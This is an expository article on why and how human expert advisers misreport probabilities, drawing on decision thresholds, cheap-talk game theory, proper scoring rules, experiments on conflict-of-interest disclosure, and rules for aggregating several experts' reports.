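# Strategic Misreporting of Probabilities by Expert Advisers

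## What does it mean for an expert to misreport a probability?

An expert strategically misreports a probability when she gives a number other than the one she believes, in order to bring about some result. An engineer might overstate the chance that a dam will fail so that the owner pays for repairs. An economist might understate the chance of a recession to stay close to her colleagues' forecasts. Meteorologists were complaining about the practice in their own field by 1950, and statisticians studied it over the next two decades. Economists have since modeled when an adviser will tell the truth to someone who must act on her advice. Most of this work concerns events such as rain or next year's economic growth, where forecasts can be checked soon afterwards. Forecasts of catastrophes are harder to check, because the forecasters may not live to see whether the catastrophe happens.

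### Credence and report

An *adviser* holds information and reports it to a *decision-maker*, who acts on the report. The adviser's *credence* is the probability she actually assigns to a claim, and her *report* is the probability she states. She misreports when her report differs from her credence because of the effects she expects the report to have. Misreporting includes overstatement, understatement and deliberate vagueness, as when an adviser with a credence of 2% says only that she "cannot rule it out".

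An expert can be wrong without misreporting. An adviser who sincerely says 2% about things that happen one time in ten is a poor forecaster, but she reports what she believes. Honest experts can also disagree widely. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, stress that a forecaster's probability reflects her own belief and may differ from a colleague's, and they think it misleading to call it the event's "true" probability. Economic forecasters seem to read the same public data through different models, according to Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*. An adviser who has little idea of the probability may say "somewhere between 0.1% and 10%" in good faith, but a colleague who privately believes it is 2% is misreporting if she gives the same range to avoid committing herself.

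Nobody can observe an expert's credence, and Ottaviani and Sørensen give a reason to be cautious about inferring misreporting from a pattern of errors. An honest forecast of next year's growth is a weighted average of what everyone already expected and what the forecaster's private evidence suggests, so in an extreme year it will tend to be less extreme than the actual figure. The two economists note that the popular press often takes this pattern for herding, though honest forecasters with imperfect information would produce it as well.

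The older literature calls misreporting "hedging", which can be confusing because the word has a different everyday meaning. In everyday speech, as the weather researchers Wilson and Ebert explain, to hedge is to avoid a definite commitment, so anyone who says "30% chance of rain" is hedging. In 1967 the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Ed Epstein gave the word a technical sense, in which hedging occurs "whenever a forecaster's judgment and forecast differ". A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% and reports 20% has hedged in this sense. So has a forecaster whose office lets her say only "rain" or "no rain", because she is seldom certain of either. Misreporting, as defined here, is a little narrower, because it requires that the adviser chose to make the forecast differ from the judgment for the sake of the effects. The forecaster restricted to "rain" or "no rain" made no such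 choice, so she is not misreporting.

### The action threshold

A probability matters to a decision-maker because at some point it becomes high enough to act on. Where that point lies depends on what action costs and what it saves. Suppose protection costs c whether or not the disaster comes, and prevents a loss L if it does. At probability p, going without protection costs pL on average. Protecting costs c. So protection is worth its price when pL ≥ c, which is to say when

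p ≥ c/L.

The ratio c/L is the *action threshold*, the probability at or above which a person would want the protective action taken. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking when the forecast probability exceeds 10%. The derivation assumes that protection fully prevents L and that the decision-maker cares only about average cost. Someone whose dread of a loss grows faster than its size would act at a lower probability.

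Two people can therefore agree about a probability and still disagree about what to do. Here is the example that the later sections will use. A regulator must decide whether to order a safety measure that costs £10 million. He values the loss it would prevent at £200 million, so his threshold is 5%. His adviser puts the loss at £1 billion, perhaps because she counts harm to people outside his jurisdiction, so hers is 1%. Her credence that the disaster will happen is 2%. (The sums are illustrative; only the three percentages matter.)

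| Her report, if he believes it | What the regulator does | Expected cost by her values | Expected cost by his values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2%" | Nothing | £20 million | £4 million |
| "5%" | Orders the measure | £10 million | £10 million |

If she honestly reports 2%, he will not adopt the measure she wants. By her values, that outcome is £10 million worse than if she reports 5% and he believes her, but by his values the false report costs £6 million. She is tempted to misreport only because her credence lies between their two thresholds. If it were 0.5%, neither of them would want the measure, and if it were 8%, both would, so she could tell the truth and still get the outcome she wants.

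The adviser has substituted her own judgement of how bad the disaster would be for his, while appearing to speak only about how likely it is. A related worry arose in early weather forecasting. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, considers a forecaster who may say only "adverse weather" or "no adverse weather", and so must choose a probability at which to start warning. In his worked example, which uses one hypothetical set of underlying probabilities, she warns on 45% of occasions if her threshold is 30%, and on 30% of occasions if it is 50%. Any threshold will suit some users and mislead others, so she is in effect making their decisions without knowing their costs. Wilks credits a 1950 paper by Irving Gringorten with the argument that probability forecasts allow the two roles to stay separate, because the forecaster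 supplies p and each user compares it with his own c/L. This separation depends on the forecaster reporting the p she believes.

### Two families of motive

The adviser in the example has a *stake*, meaning whatever she gains or loses from the decision itself, apart from any reward for accuracy. A stake can be unselfish, as hers is, and it can push the reported number down as well as up. Suppose instead that she works for the company that would pay for the measure, her threshold is 10%, and her credence is 7%. The regulator would act on an honest report, so she has a reason to say "4%".

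Other advisers care little about what the regulator does and a good deal about what he thinks of them. Ottaviani and Sørensen call forecasters "partisan" when their payoff depends on the decisions others make with the forecast. They set partisan forecasters aside and study those who want to win a forecasting contest or to seem well informed. Career interest can also lead an adviser to report too high or too low a probability. Ottaviani and Sørensen quote the economist Dean Croushore, who suggested in 1997 that some participants in forecast surveys shade towards the consensus to avoid bad publicity when wrong, while others make unusually bold forecasts to stand out. An adviser with a credence of 2% whose colleagues all say 0.5% might say 1% to be safe, or 10% in the hope of being remembered as the one who foresaw the event.

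An expert's motive for misreporting can be hard to classify. In 1972 Murphy and Winkler surveyed the forecasters of the US National Weather Service and received 689 replies to 1,015 questionnaires (*Probability Forecasts*, 1974). About half the respondents indicated that their impression of how the public understood rain probabilities affected the numbers they issued. Some moved towards a flat yes or no, and others towards the long-run frequency of rain. They had no financial stake in the public's response, but they are probably closer to the adviser with a stake than to the careerist, since they were thinking about how the public would interpret the number. Their motive looks benign, though, and the survey relies on self-reports.

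### Cheap talk and equilibrium

The adviser's "5%" achieves her aim only if the regulator believes it, and he may have considered her motives. Economists analyse such situations as *cheap talk*, meaning communication that is free to the speaker and binds no one. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a firm, Rayco, that wants to place a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows her ability. If she prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. If instead the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability even if hers were low, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

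In an *equilibrium*, the adviser's way of reporting and the audience's way of interpreting reports are each the best response to the other. When Sally wants the job that suits her, her honesty and Rayco's trust form an equilibrium. Honesty and trust don't form one in the regulator's case, because if he takes every number at face value, his adviser does better to say "5%" whenever her credence is between 1% and 5%. Once he realizes this, he can infer from "5%" only that her credence is at least 1%, and whether he should act on that depends on how high her credences above 1% tend to be. So she deceives him only until he works out what she wants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982) gave economists their standard model of this situation, in which a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver whose action determines the welfare of both.

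Some equilibria are implausible as predictions. In models of cheap talk, there is always one in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd when the two have the same interests, because people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. These models assume an adviser who says whatever serves their interests, but a real adviser may say "2%" because it is true, even if the regulator then does nothing.

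### Paying for honesty

Forecasters first worried that the way their offices graded them encouraged misreporting, a distortion unrelated to anyone's decision. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that a weather forecaster could end up "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. He proposed a score that he believed would not encourage this.

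For an event that either happens or does not, write p for the report and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score* is the penalty

(p − x)²,

averaged over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and a perfectly wrong one scores 1. (Brier added up the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", so his own scale runs to 2.) On that original scale, ten actual rain forecasts in his paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

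To turn the penalty into a payment, pay the adviser 1 − (p − x)². Let q be her credence. She expects x to be 1 with probability q, so the penalty she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report does not affect the term q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is zero when her report equals her credence and positive otherwise, so her expected payment is highest only when p = q. A payment formula with this property is a *strictly proper scoring rule*. If the adviser with a credence of 2% reports 5%, her expected payment falls by (0.03)², or 0.0009, where the maximum payment is 1.

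The leftover term shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1, so an expert who finds out more can expect to earn more. This is roughly why Clemen (2002), in *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules*, treats such rules as contracts that reward expertise as well as honesty. He finds, however, that the decision-maker must know a lot about the expert's costs to set the terms correctly.

Plausible penalty formulas can fail the test. One example is the distance between report and outcome, |p − x|. The expected penalty is then q + p(1 − 2q), which is smallest at p = 0 for any credence q below one half. An adviser with a credence of 2% and no stake at all would do best to report 0%. A decision-maker who paid experts this way would get false reassurance about every risk they considered less likely than not.

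The *logarithmic score* passes because its expected payment is highest at p = q. Its penalty is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not, so the expected payment is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). The slope of this expression in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q, zero at q, and negative above it. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a disaster strikes, the Brier penalty for having said one in a thousand (0.998) is almost the same as for having said one in a million (0.999998), whereas the logarithmic penalty doubles. For having said zero, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. Winkler distinguished between using a payment formula to keep an assessor honest and using it to evaluate her, and found that only the logarithmic score is compatible with both uses.

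These results came mostly from meteorology and statistics. The US Weather Bureau began issuing official rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and papers on hedging and on assessing forecasters followed within three years. Jolliffe and Stephenson trace the idea of a proper score at least as far back as 1968. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) extended McCarthy's earlier mathematical description of proper scores to forecasts of a whole range of outcomes.

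The proof of properness assumes that someone observes the outcome and pays the adviser accordingly, and that the adviser cares only about her expected payment. The regulator's adviser also cares about the safety measure, which may well be worth more to her than 0.0009 of a fee. For many catastrophic risks, nobody will know the outcome in time to pay the adviser.

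## What can an adviser who wants a particular decision credibly say?

### A yes-or-no decision

The regulator's threshold for ordering the £10 million safety measure is 5%, and his adviser's is 1%. If he knows her threshold but not her credence, he can learn at most whether her credence is above or below 1% from what she tells him. He cannot take an exact number from her at face value, and giving her more numbers to choose from does not help, because he can only order the measure or not.

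Whether "above 1%" is enough to make him order the measure depends on what he thought before he asked. Suppose he initially considers every probability between 0 and 20% equally likely. The probabilities above 1% then average 10.5%, which is over his threshold, so he orders the measure when she warns him. Those below 1% average 0.5%, so he skips it when she reassures him. He ends up making the decision she would have made in his place. He still gains a little by his own values. Without advice he would always have ordered the measure, since his initial average is 10%, and her reassurance spares him the expense one time in twenty. That is worth £450,000 to him on average, whereas knowing her credence would be worth £1.25 million.

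Now suppose he initially thinks the probability is somewhere between 0 and 8%. Her warning tells him only that it is above 1%, and the probabilities in that range average 4.5%, so he ignores every warning. Even if her credence is 7%, when both would want the measure, she can't get him to order it. A more moderate adviser with a threshold of 3% could, because her warning would raise his estimate to 5.5%, and he would act.

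Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, reach a similar result for a decision-maker who must accept or reject a project of uncertain quality. If the adviser's bias is small, she persuades the decision-maker, and the outcome is the same as if she had decided herself.

An adviser who says "above 1%" when her credence is 2% is misreporting by being deliberately vague. Her statement is true, but it leaves out what matters most to the regulator, that her credence is below 5%.

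### Decisions of degree

Many decisions are a matter of degree. A regulator, for example, may choose how much to spend on protection against a disaster, and will spend more the likelier he thinks it is. Crawford and Sobel analysed decisions of this kind, and economists usually use one simple version of their model. In this version, the adviser knows a number θ between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker initially considers every value equally likely. He chooses an action a and loses (a − θ)², so he wants a to equal θ. She loses (a − θ − b)², so she wants a to exceed θ by a fixed amount b. He knows b, which is called her *bias*.

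If he believed exact reports, she would add b to each of them, so exact reports cannot survive in equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel proved that she instead divides the range into intervals and, in effect, tells him only which interval contains θ. (The theorem is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a sound one.)

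Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the arithmetic that fixes the intervals. When he hears an interval, he chooses its midpoint. Take two neighbouring intervals, one from r to s and the next from s to t. If θ is exactly s, she must be indifferent between the two messages, or she would want to move the boundary. So her ideal action, s + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

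s + b = ½ [(r + s)/2 + (s + t)/2],

which rearranges to

t − s = (s − r) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. With n intervals, the lowest of length ℓ, the lengths add up to nℓ + 2bn(n − 1), and this must equal 1. That leaves a positive ℓ only if

b < 1/(2n(n − 1)).

If b = 0.05, she can send at most three distinct messages, because three intervals require b < 1/12, or about 0.083, and four require b < 1/24, or about 0.042. The lowest interval has length 1/3 − 0.2, or about 0.133, and the next two have lengths of about 0.333 and 0.533. The cuts therefore fall at about 0.133 and 0.467, and he responds to the three messages with actions of about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. At the lower cut her ideal action is about 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.3, so she is indifferent between the first two messages, as equilibrium requires.

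The same formulas give the results for other biases. The last column compares the decision-maker's average squared error with what it would be if he heard nothing.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Length of lowest interval | Length of highest interval | Error left, as a share of the error with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 37% |
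| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Suppose the regulator considers every probability from 0 to 10% equally likely, and his adviser always wants him to spend as if the probability were half a percentage point higher than her credence, which is a bias of 0.05 on the model's scale. She can credibly say "below 1.3%", "between 1.3% and 4.7%" or "above 4.7%". If her credence is 2%, she will give the middle report, and he will spend as if the probability were 3%, the midpoint of that range.

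An alarmist can therefore be more precise when she reports a low risk than when she reports a high one. She has little reason to call a serious risk small, so he can believe her when she reports a small one. He can believe her higher claims only if the next band up is so wide that claiming it would make him overreact even by her standards. The pattern reverses for an adviser who wants to play the risk down, such as an engineer employed by the company that would pay for the measure. With a bias of −0.05 the cuts are at 0.533 and 0.867, and this adviser's most precise claim is that the risk is very high.

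The adviser doesn't benefit from being able to misreport. The decision-maker allows for her bias, so his action is right on average. Her expected loss is about 0.018 in the three-message equilibrium, but it would be b², or 0.0025, if she could commit to reporting θ exactly.

This is also the best case, since equilibria with only one or two messages exist at the same bias. Jain and Roy assume that the two parties use as many messages as they can, on the grounds that both prefer it, but they concede that nothing rules out an equilibrium in which the decision maker ignores the adviser.

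### Credulous listeners and costly lies

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser's choice of words makes no difference. She could announce her three intervals as "1%, 2%, 3%" or as "97%, 98%, 99%", and the decision maker would interpret them equally well. The model therefore can't explain why people with a stake, such as stock analysts, so often exaggerate. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports that American analysts issued about six "Buy" recommendations for every "Sell" in the early 1990s and about fifty by the end of the decade. Of the 16 analysts who followed the energy company Enron, 11 rated it "Buy" or "Strong Buy" less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy.

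Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, explain exaggeration by supposing that some listeners take reports literally. Let the true value be x, and suppose the adviser wants the average listener to respond as if it were x + b. A share α of listeners believes whatever number m she states. The rest know how she behaves and work back to x. The average response is αm + (1 − α)x, and she gets what she wants by setting

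m = x + b/α.

Suppose an adviser thinks a flood would do £100 million of damage but wants people, on average, to prepare for £110 million. If one listener in five is credulous, she says £150 million. If only one in twenty is, she says £300 million. Sophisticated listeners prepare for £100 million either way, while credulous ones prepare for whatever figure she gives. As the public becomes warier, she exaggerates more, which does more harm to those who still believe her. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible reason to force banks to separate their research from their investment business. The rule would protect naive investors without affecting those who already discount the research.

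An adviser may also lose something by lying, because she dislikes it or because she could be caught and penalised. In a second example, Kartik and colleagues set this loss at k(m − x)², where m is her report and x is the true value, and assume that all the listeners are sophisticated. Her exaggeration is zero at the lowest possible value of x and grows towards b/k as x rises. The listeners correct for it completely, so she suffers the loss and deceives nobody. She still exaggerates because the listeners would subtract the usual amount from an honest report and underestimate x.

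These results need a quantity with no upper limit, such as damage in pounds, but a probability cannot exceed 100%. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) covers scales with a maximum. Advisers who observe low values still reveal them, in inflated form. But each must claim more than the one below her, so above some value there are no higher claims left and everyone claims the maximum. If there is a strong disincentive to lie, reports are close to the truth. If the disincentive is very weak, most advisers claim the maximum. They can still convey something by how they phrase it, but no more than in ordinary cheap talk.

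Strategic misreporting also makes it harder for an honest adviser to be believed. Suppose the regulator has learned from experience that advisers in her position report probabilities about one percentage point too high. When she truthfully says "2%", he infers 1%. To make him believe 2%, she would have to say "3%". This could matter a good deal for warnings about catastrophes, because people may assume that all such experts exaggerate and discount the warnings of one who doesn't.

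Kartik also considers how lying costs affect vague statements. Suppose an adviser wants the regulator to think the risk is high, and she can be as vague as she likes but can say nothing false. If her credence were at the top of the plausible range, she would say so. When she doesn't, he can rule out the top. An adviser just below it then has a reason to state her credence too, to avoid being mistaken for one lower still, and the argument continues down the range. Economists call this "unraveling". If an alarmist who will not lie says only that she "cannot rule out" a disaster, the regulator therefore has a reason to think it unlikely. If she wanted to play the risk down, the same phrase would give him a reason to think the risk is high.

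### What happened in the laboratory

Economists have tested Crawford and Sobel's model on paid volunteers, mostly students. Cai and Wang ran one such experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, and reported it in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (working paper 2003, published 2006). A computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number only to the sender, who sent a message about it to the receiver. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most when the action matched the number, and the sender earned most when the action exceeded the number by d, which both players knew. Nobody played with the same partner twice.

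Cai and Wang used three correlations to measure how much information got through. For each correlation, the table gives the value in the most informative equilibrium, then the value they observed.

| d | Rounds of play | Secret number and message | Message and action | Secret number and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 70 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
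| 2 | 390 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 580 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

As the theory implies, less information got through as the players' interests diverged. But except at the smallest d, senders revealed more and receivers relied on the messages more than they would in equilibrium. Cai and Wang call this "overcommunication". At d = 4 the messages still carried some information, though in equilibrium they would carry none. When a sender said "5", for instance, the secret number averaged 3.25.

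Receivers made poor use of this information. At d = 4 they earned an average of 65.8 points a round, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium. Receivers were right to treat the messages as informative, but many discounted them too little.

The students seem to have differed in how far ahead they thought. Some senders always told the truth, while others added d to the true number. Some receivers always believed the message, while others subtracted d from it. Cai and Wang could fit about three-quarters of the players into categories like these. Kartik and colleagues assume roughly this mixture of the credulous and the wary.

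Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also found overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects, both in the five-number game and in a simpler one with three. Cai and Wang saw no clear change in overcommunication over 31 rounds, but it may not always last. In Minozzi and Woon's (2016) *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders with private preferences advised each receiver, and exaggeration grew over time until communication broke down.

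It is unclear how well these results carry over to a regulator. Cai and Wang's receivers knew exactly what the sender wanted, and they saw the secret number after every round. A regulator who asks advisers about a rare disaster usually gets no such feedback, so he has less chance to learn how much to discount their advice. His advisers may also have more scruples, or more at stake, than students playing for a few dollars.

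### Does it help to disclose the stake?

In the models above, the decision-maker knows what the adviser wants. Real decision-makers often don't, and the usual remedy is to make advisers disclose their conflicts of interest. Disclosure is meant to make them more sceptical, so that they rely less on biased advice and make better decisions.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effects of disclosing a conflict of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. According to Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, they divided 146 Carnegie Mellon University students into advisers and estimators and asked them to estimate the value of the cash in six jars. People didn't discount biased advice as much as they should have, even when they knew about the conflict, and advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice than those who did not.

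Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may exaggerate more to compensate, and she may feel less obliged to be fair because the listener "has been warned". Cain suggests in his dissertation that listeners adjust too little partly because people find it hard to disregard a number they have heard. He cites an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone numbers, treated the result as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses tended towards the year they had computed, even though it was irrelevant.

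Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later examined the two explanations separately in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In a direct replication published in 2019, Sunita Sah again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. But she found little or no evidence that disclosure affected the people they advised, who were not noticeably less accurate and did not discount the advice more. So the evidence that disclosure makes advisers distort more is stronger than the evidence that it harms the people they advise.

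Disclosing a conflict of interest may also do harm that advisers don't intend. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah report in *The Limits of Transparency* that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it. Rejecting the advice can look like an accusation or a refusal to help the adviser.

Some experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments tend to be unrealistic because they make it too obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. Patients rarely have such a clear sign about a doctor, or regulators about a scientist, who may sincerely believe an estimate that her interests have influenced. This objection seems reasonable, but it comes from one of the researchers whose own results are in dispute. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*,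 suggest that competition between advisers may also make disclosure less necessary. They base this on another experiment with jars of coins, in which the advisers had reputations to protect, though they too conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse.

Disclosure helps most clearly when advisers can avoid the conflict. Medical Xpress (2014) describes experiments, one with 248 participants, in which advisers could choose whether to accept incentives that put them in conflict with the people they advised. Those who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it, and when disclosure was voluntary they avoided the conflict and then advertised that they had none. Loewenstein concluded that disclosure does little good "when conflicts are unavoidable". Unlike a scientist who can turn down a consulting fee, the regulator's adviser cannot give up her view of how bad the disaster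 would be in order to seem impartial.

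## How does the way reports are combined change what experts gain by misreporting?

A body that faces a serious risk usually consults several experts, and they usually disagree. When a volcano becomes restless, for example, the authorities ask scientists for probabilities and then have to merge the answers. A *combining rule* is the method that turns several reports into one number or one decision. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, point out that the US Food and Drug Administration follows its advisory committees about 70% of the time, and that conflicts of interest on those committees have caused several controversies.

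Suppose five experts with credences of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 8% advise a body that orders a safety measure if their combined figure is at least 5%. Assume for now that all five agree with that threshold, so the experts at 5% and 8% want the measure and the other three don't.

| Combining rule | Result if all are honest | Measure ordered? | Who could reverse this alone by misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
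| Average | 3.8% | No | Any expert who adds 6 points to her report |
| Median (middle report) | 3% | No | The 1%, 2% or 3% expert, by saying 5% |
| Highest report | 8% | Yes | Nobody |
| Lowest report | 1% | No | Nobody |
| Geometric average of the odds | 3.0% | No | Any expert, but the 8% expert must say 55% |

### Averages

Five reports must add up to 25 points to average 5%, and the honest reports add up to 19. The 8% expert can make up the missing 6 by reporting 14%. If the three lowest experts expect this and report zero, she needs to report 20%. If the 5% expert also reported zero, a report of 25% would still be enough.

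The three experts who want a low figure can take only 6 points off the total, because no report can go below zero, while the 8% expert could add 92. In a panel of n experts with an action threshold of t, one report of nt forces action whatever the others report. At a threshold of 1%, for example, one member of a panel of 50 can force action by reporting 50%. Averaging therefore favours alarmists on catastrophic risks, which often call for action at low probabilities.

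Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, analyze averaging when everyone reports strategically. They assume that each voter wants the average to be as close as possible to her own preferred value, and they prove that only one result is possible in equilibrium. Voters who would prefer a lower result report zero, and those who would prefer a higher one report the maximum. In the five-expert example, the top expert reports 40%, the other four report zero, and the average is 8%. This equals the top expert's true credence, so she has no reason to change her report, and the others cannot lower theirs any further.

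Renault and Trannoy consider limiting what voters may report, because a minority can otherwise gain too much influence. If the body refuses any report above 10%, the two experts with the highest estimates both report 10%, the rest report zero, and the result is 4%. But the limit also prevents an expert who sincerely believes the probability is 30% from saying so.

### The median and Moulin's theorem

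Under the median rule, the 8% expert gains nothing by saying 14%, or even 100%, because the middle report is still 3%. She could change the result only by saying less than 3%, which would move it further from her own view. Similarly, the 1% expert could only raise the result, and the 3% expert already has the result she would choose. So if each expert prefers results nearer her own credence, nobody gains by misreporting.

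The argument assumes that experts' preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each expert has one favourite result and likes results less as they move away from it in either direction. If experts can have any preferences, the only rule that never rewards misreporting is to let one of them dictate the result. For single-peaked preferences, *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) describes all the rules that never reward misreporting, treat everyone alike and are efficient, meaning that no other result would suit some people better and nobody worse. Every such rule takes the median of the reports together with some fixed numbers, which economists call "phantom voters". There are fewer phantom voters than people.

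With five experts there are four phantoms. If two are at 0% and two at 100%, they cancel out, which leaves the ordinary median. If all four are at 100%, the result is the highest report, and if all four are at 0%, it is the lowest. So an expert who only wants the panel's figure to be near her own credence has no reason to misreport under these rules either.

Phantoms at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% give a compromise between the median and the average. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) shows that, when there are only two possible outcomes, this even spacing gives the only continuous rule that treats all experts alike, gives them nothing to gain by misreporting, and is proportional. Proportional means that if two of the five experts are certain of a disaster and three are certain there won't be one, the result is 40%. For the original five experts, the rule gives 8%, the same result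 that Renault and Trannoy's strategic voters reach under averaging, but the experts can report truthfully.

Laraki and Varloot extend Moulin's result to experts who report a probability for each possible severity of a disaster, such as each level on a scale of volcanic eruptions. For each level, the body takes the median of the experts' probabilities that the eruption will be no worse than that. No expert can then bring the panel's probability at any level closer to her own by misreporting, even if nobody knows in advance which level will matter. Since the method involves no payments, Laraki and Varloot propose it for events that are far off or potentially catastrophic. However, they show that a single formula that also covers questions such as whether the eruption will be either very small or very large must again let one expert dictate.

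### When an expert wants the measure itself

Under Moulin's theorem, an expert has a reason to report the panel figure she would most like, which is her credence only if she wants the panel to adopt her credence. If the panel's expert whose credence is 2% has a threshold of 1%, as the regulator's adviser does, she wants the measure ordered and can report 5%. The reports are then 1%, 3%, 5%, 5% and 8%, the median is 5%, and the body orders the measure.

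When experts have their own thresholds for acting, taking the median of their reports amounts to a majority vote on whether to act. The median still limits the damage from misreporting. A false 5% has the same effect as a false 100% if both are above the decision maker's threshold, so nobody gains by making outlandish claims. And the measure is ordered only if a majority, honest or not, reports above that threshold.

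The highest-report rule gives much more power to an expert with a stake. Any expert can force action by reporting 5%, even if the other four are sure there is no danger. The lowest-report rule in effect requires unanimity, so any expert can block action. If all five had credences above 5% and one of them worked for the company that would pay, she could stop the measure by reporting 4%.

An expert may also think her colleagues know things she doesn't. She would then want the panel's figure to reflect their evidence as well as hers, so her ideal result would not be her own credence. Moulin's theorem fits best when the experts have already heard one another's reasons and still disagree.

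### Geometric averages and weights

Geometric averaging works on odds. A probability of 8% is odds of 8 to 92, or about 0.087. The body multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the answer back to a probability, which here is 3.0%. The 8% expert would have to claim 55% to raise the result to 5% without help from the others, so exaggeration moves the result much less than it would with an ordinary average.

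It is much more vulnerable to understatement. A single report of zero makes the product zero, whatever the other four say. Forbidding zeros doesn't solve the problem, because if the 1% expert says "one in a million" instead, the result falls from 3.0% to about 0.5%. A report of 100% would be just as decisive in the other direction, but someone who claims that a disaster is certain will have to explain why, whereas "one in a million" can pass for ordinary reassurance.

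The body can also give more weight to experts with better track records. Laraki and Varloot mention software for this kind of pooling, developed at the Technical University of Delft, that has been used to estimate the future of the polar bear population and the risk that space debris poses to crewed spaceflight. Suppose the expert whose estimate is 8% has a weight of 40% and the others have 15% each. The weighted average is 4.85%, and she can trigger action by reporting 8.4%. If her weight were 10% and the others had 22.5% each, she would have to report just over 25%.

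Weighting therefore lets the experts the body trusts most shift the combined report with a smaller lie. Weights are useful if those experts are better informed, but a good record on past questions, or on test questions with known answers, shows only that an expert knows a lot and was honest when nothing else was at stake. She can earn her weight honestly and then misreport on the one question she cares about. A weighted median is safer if she cannot influence the weights. With weights of 40% and 15%, the report that divides the total weight in half is 5%, so the body acts, and the 8% expert has no reason to exaggerate.

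### Advisers with opposed interests

A decision-maker might consult advisers who want different things instead of merging numbers. Suppose the regulator, whose threshold is 5%, hears from his usual adviser, whose threshold is 1%, and from a company engineer, whose threshold is 10%. Both advisers know the probability. When they agree, he can believe them. The difficult cases are probabilities between 1% and 10%, where the usual adviser wants the measure and the engineer doesn't.

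Suppose the probability is 3%. The engineer says so, but the adviser says 7%. The regulator would hear the same two numbers if the probability were 7% and the engineer were lying. If he orders the measure on hearing them, the adviser gains by lying when the probability is 3%. If he doesn't, the engineer gains by lying when it is 7%. As long as each of them reports only once and the regulator can only order the measure or not, he cannot get the truth from both throughout the disputed range.

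Combining reports from biased experts works better when the decision is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no choice. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two biased experts one after the other. He never learns everything they know from a single round. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, and he may then learn everything if he lets them rebut each other. For a panel on catastrophic risk, this suggests that a second alarmist adds little, at least if both have the same evidence.

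Marco Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) showed that full honesty is possible in more cases when a decision has several dimensions, such as how much to spend on flood defences and where to build them. The decision-maker can rely on each adviser for the aspect on which their interests agree, and two advisers with different biases can together cover the whole decision. This doesn't help the regulator, who only needs to know whether a single probability is above 5%.

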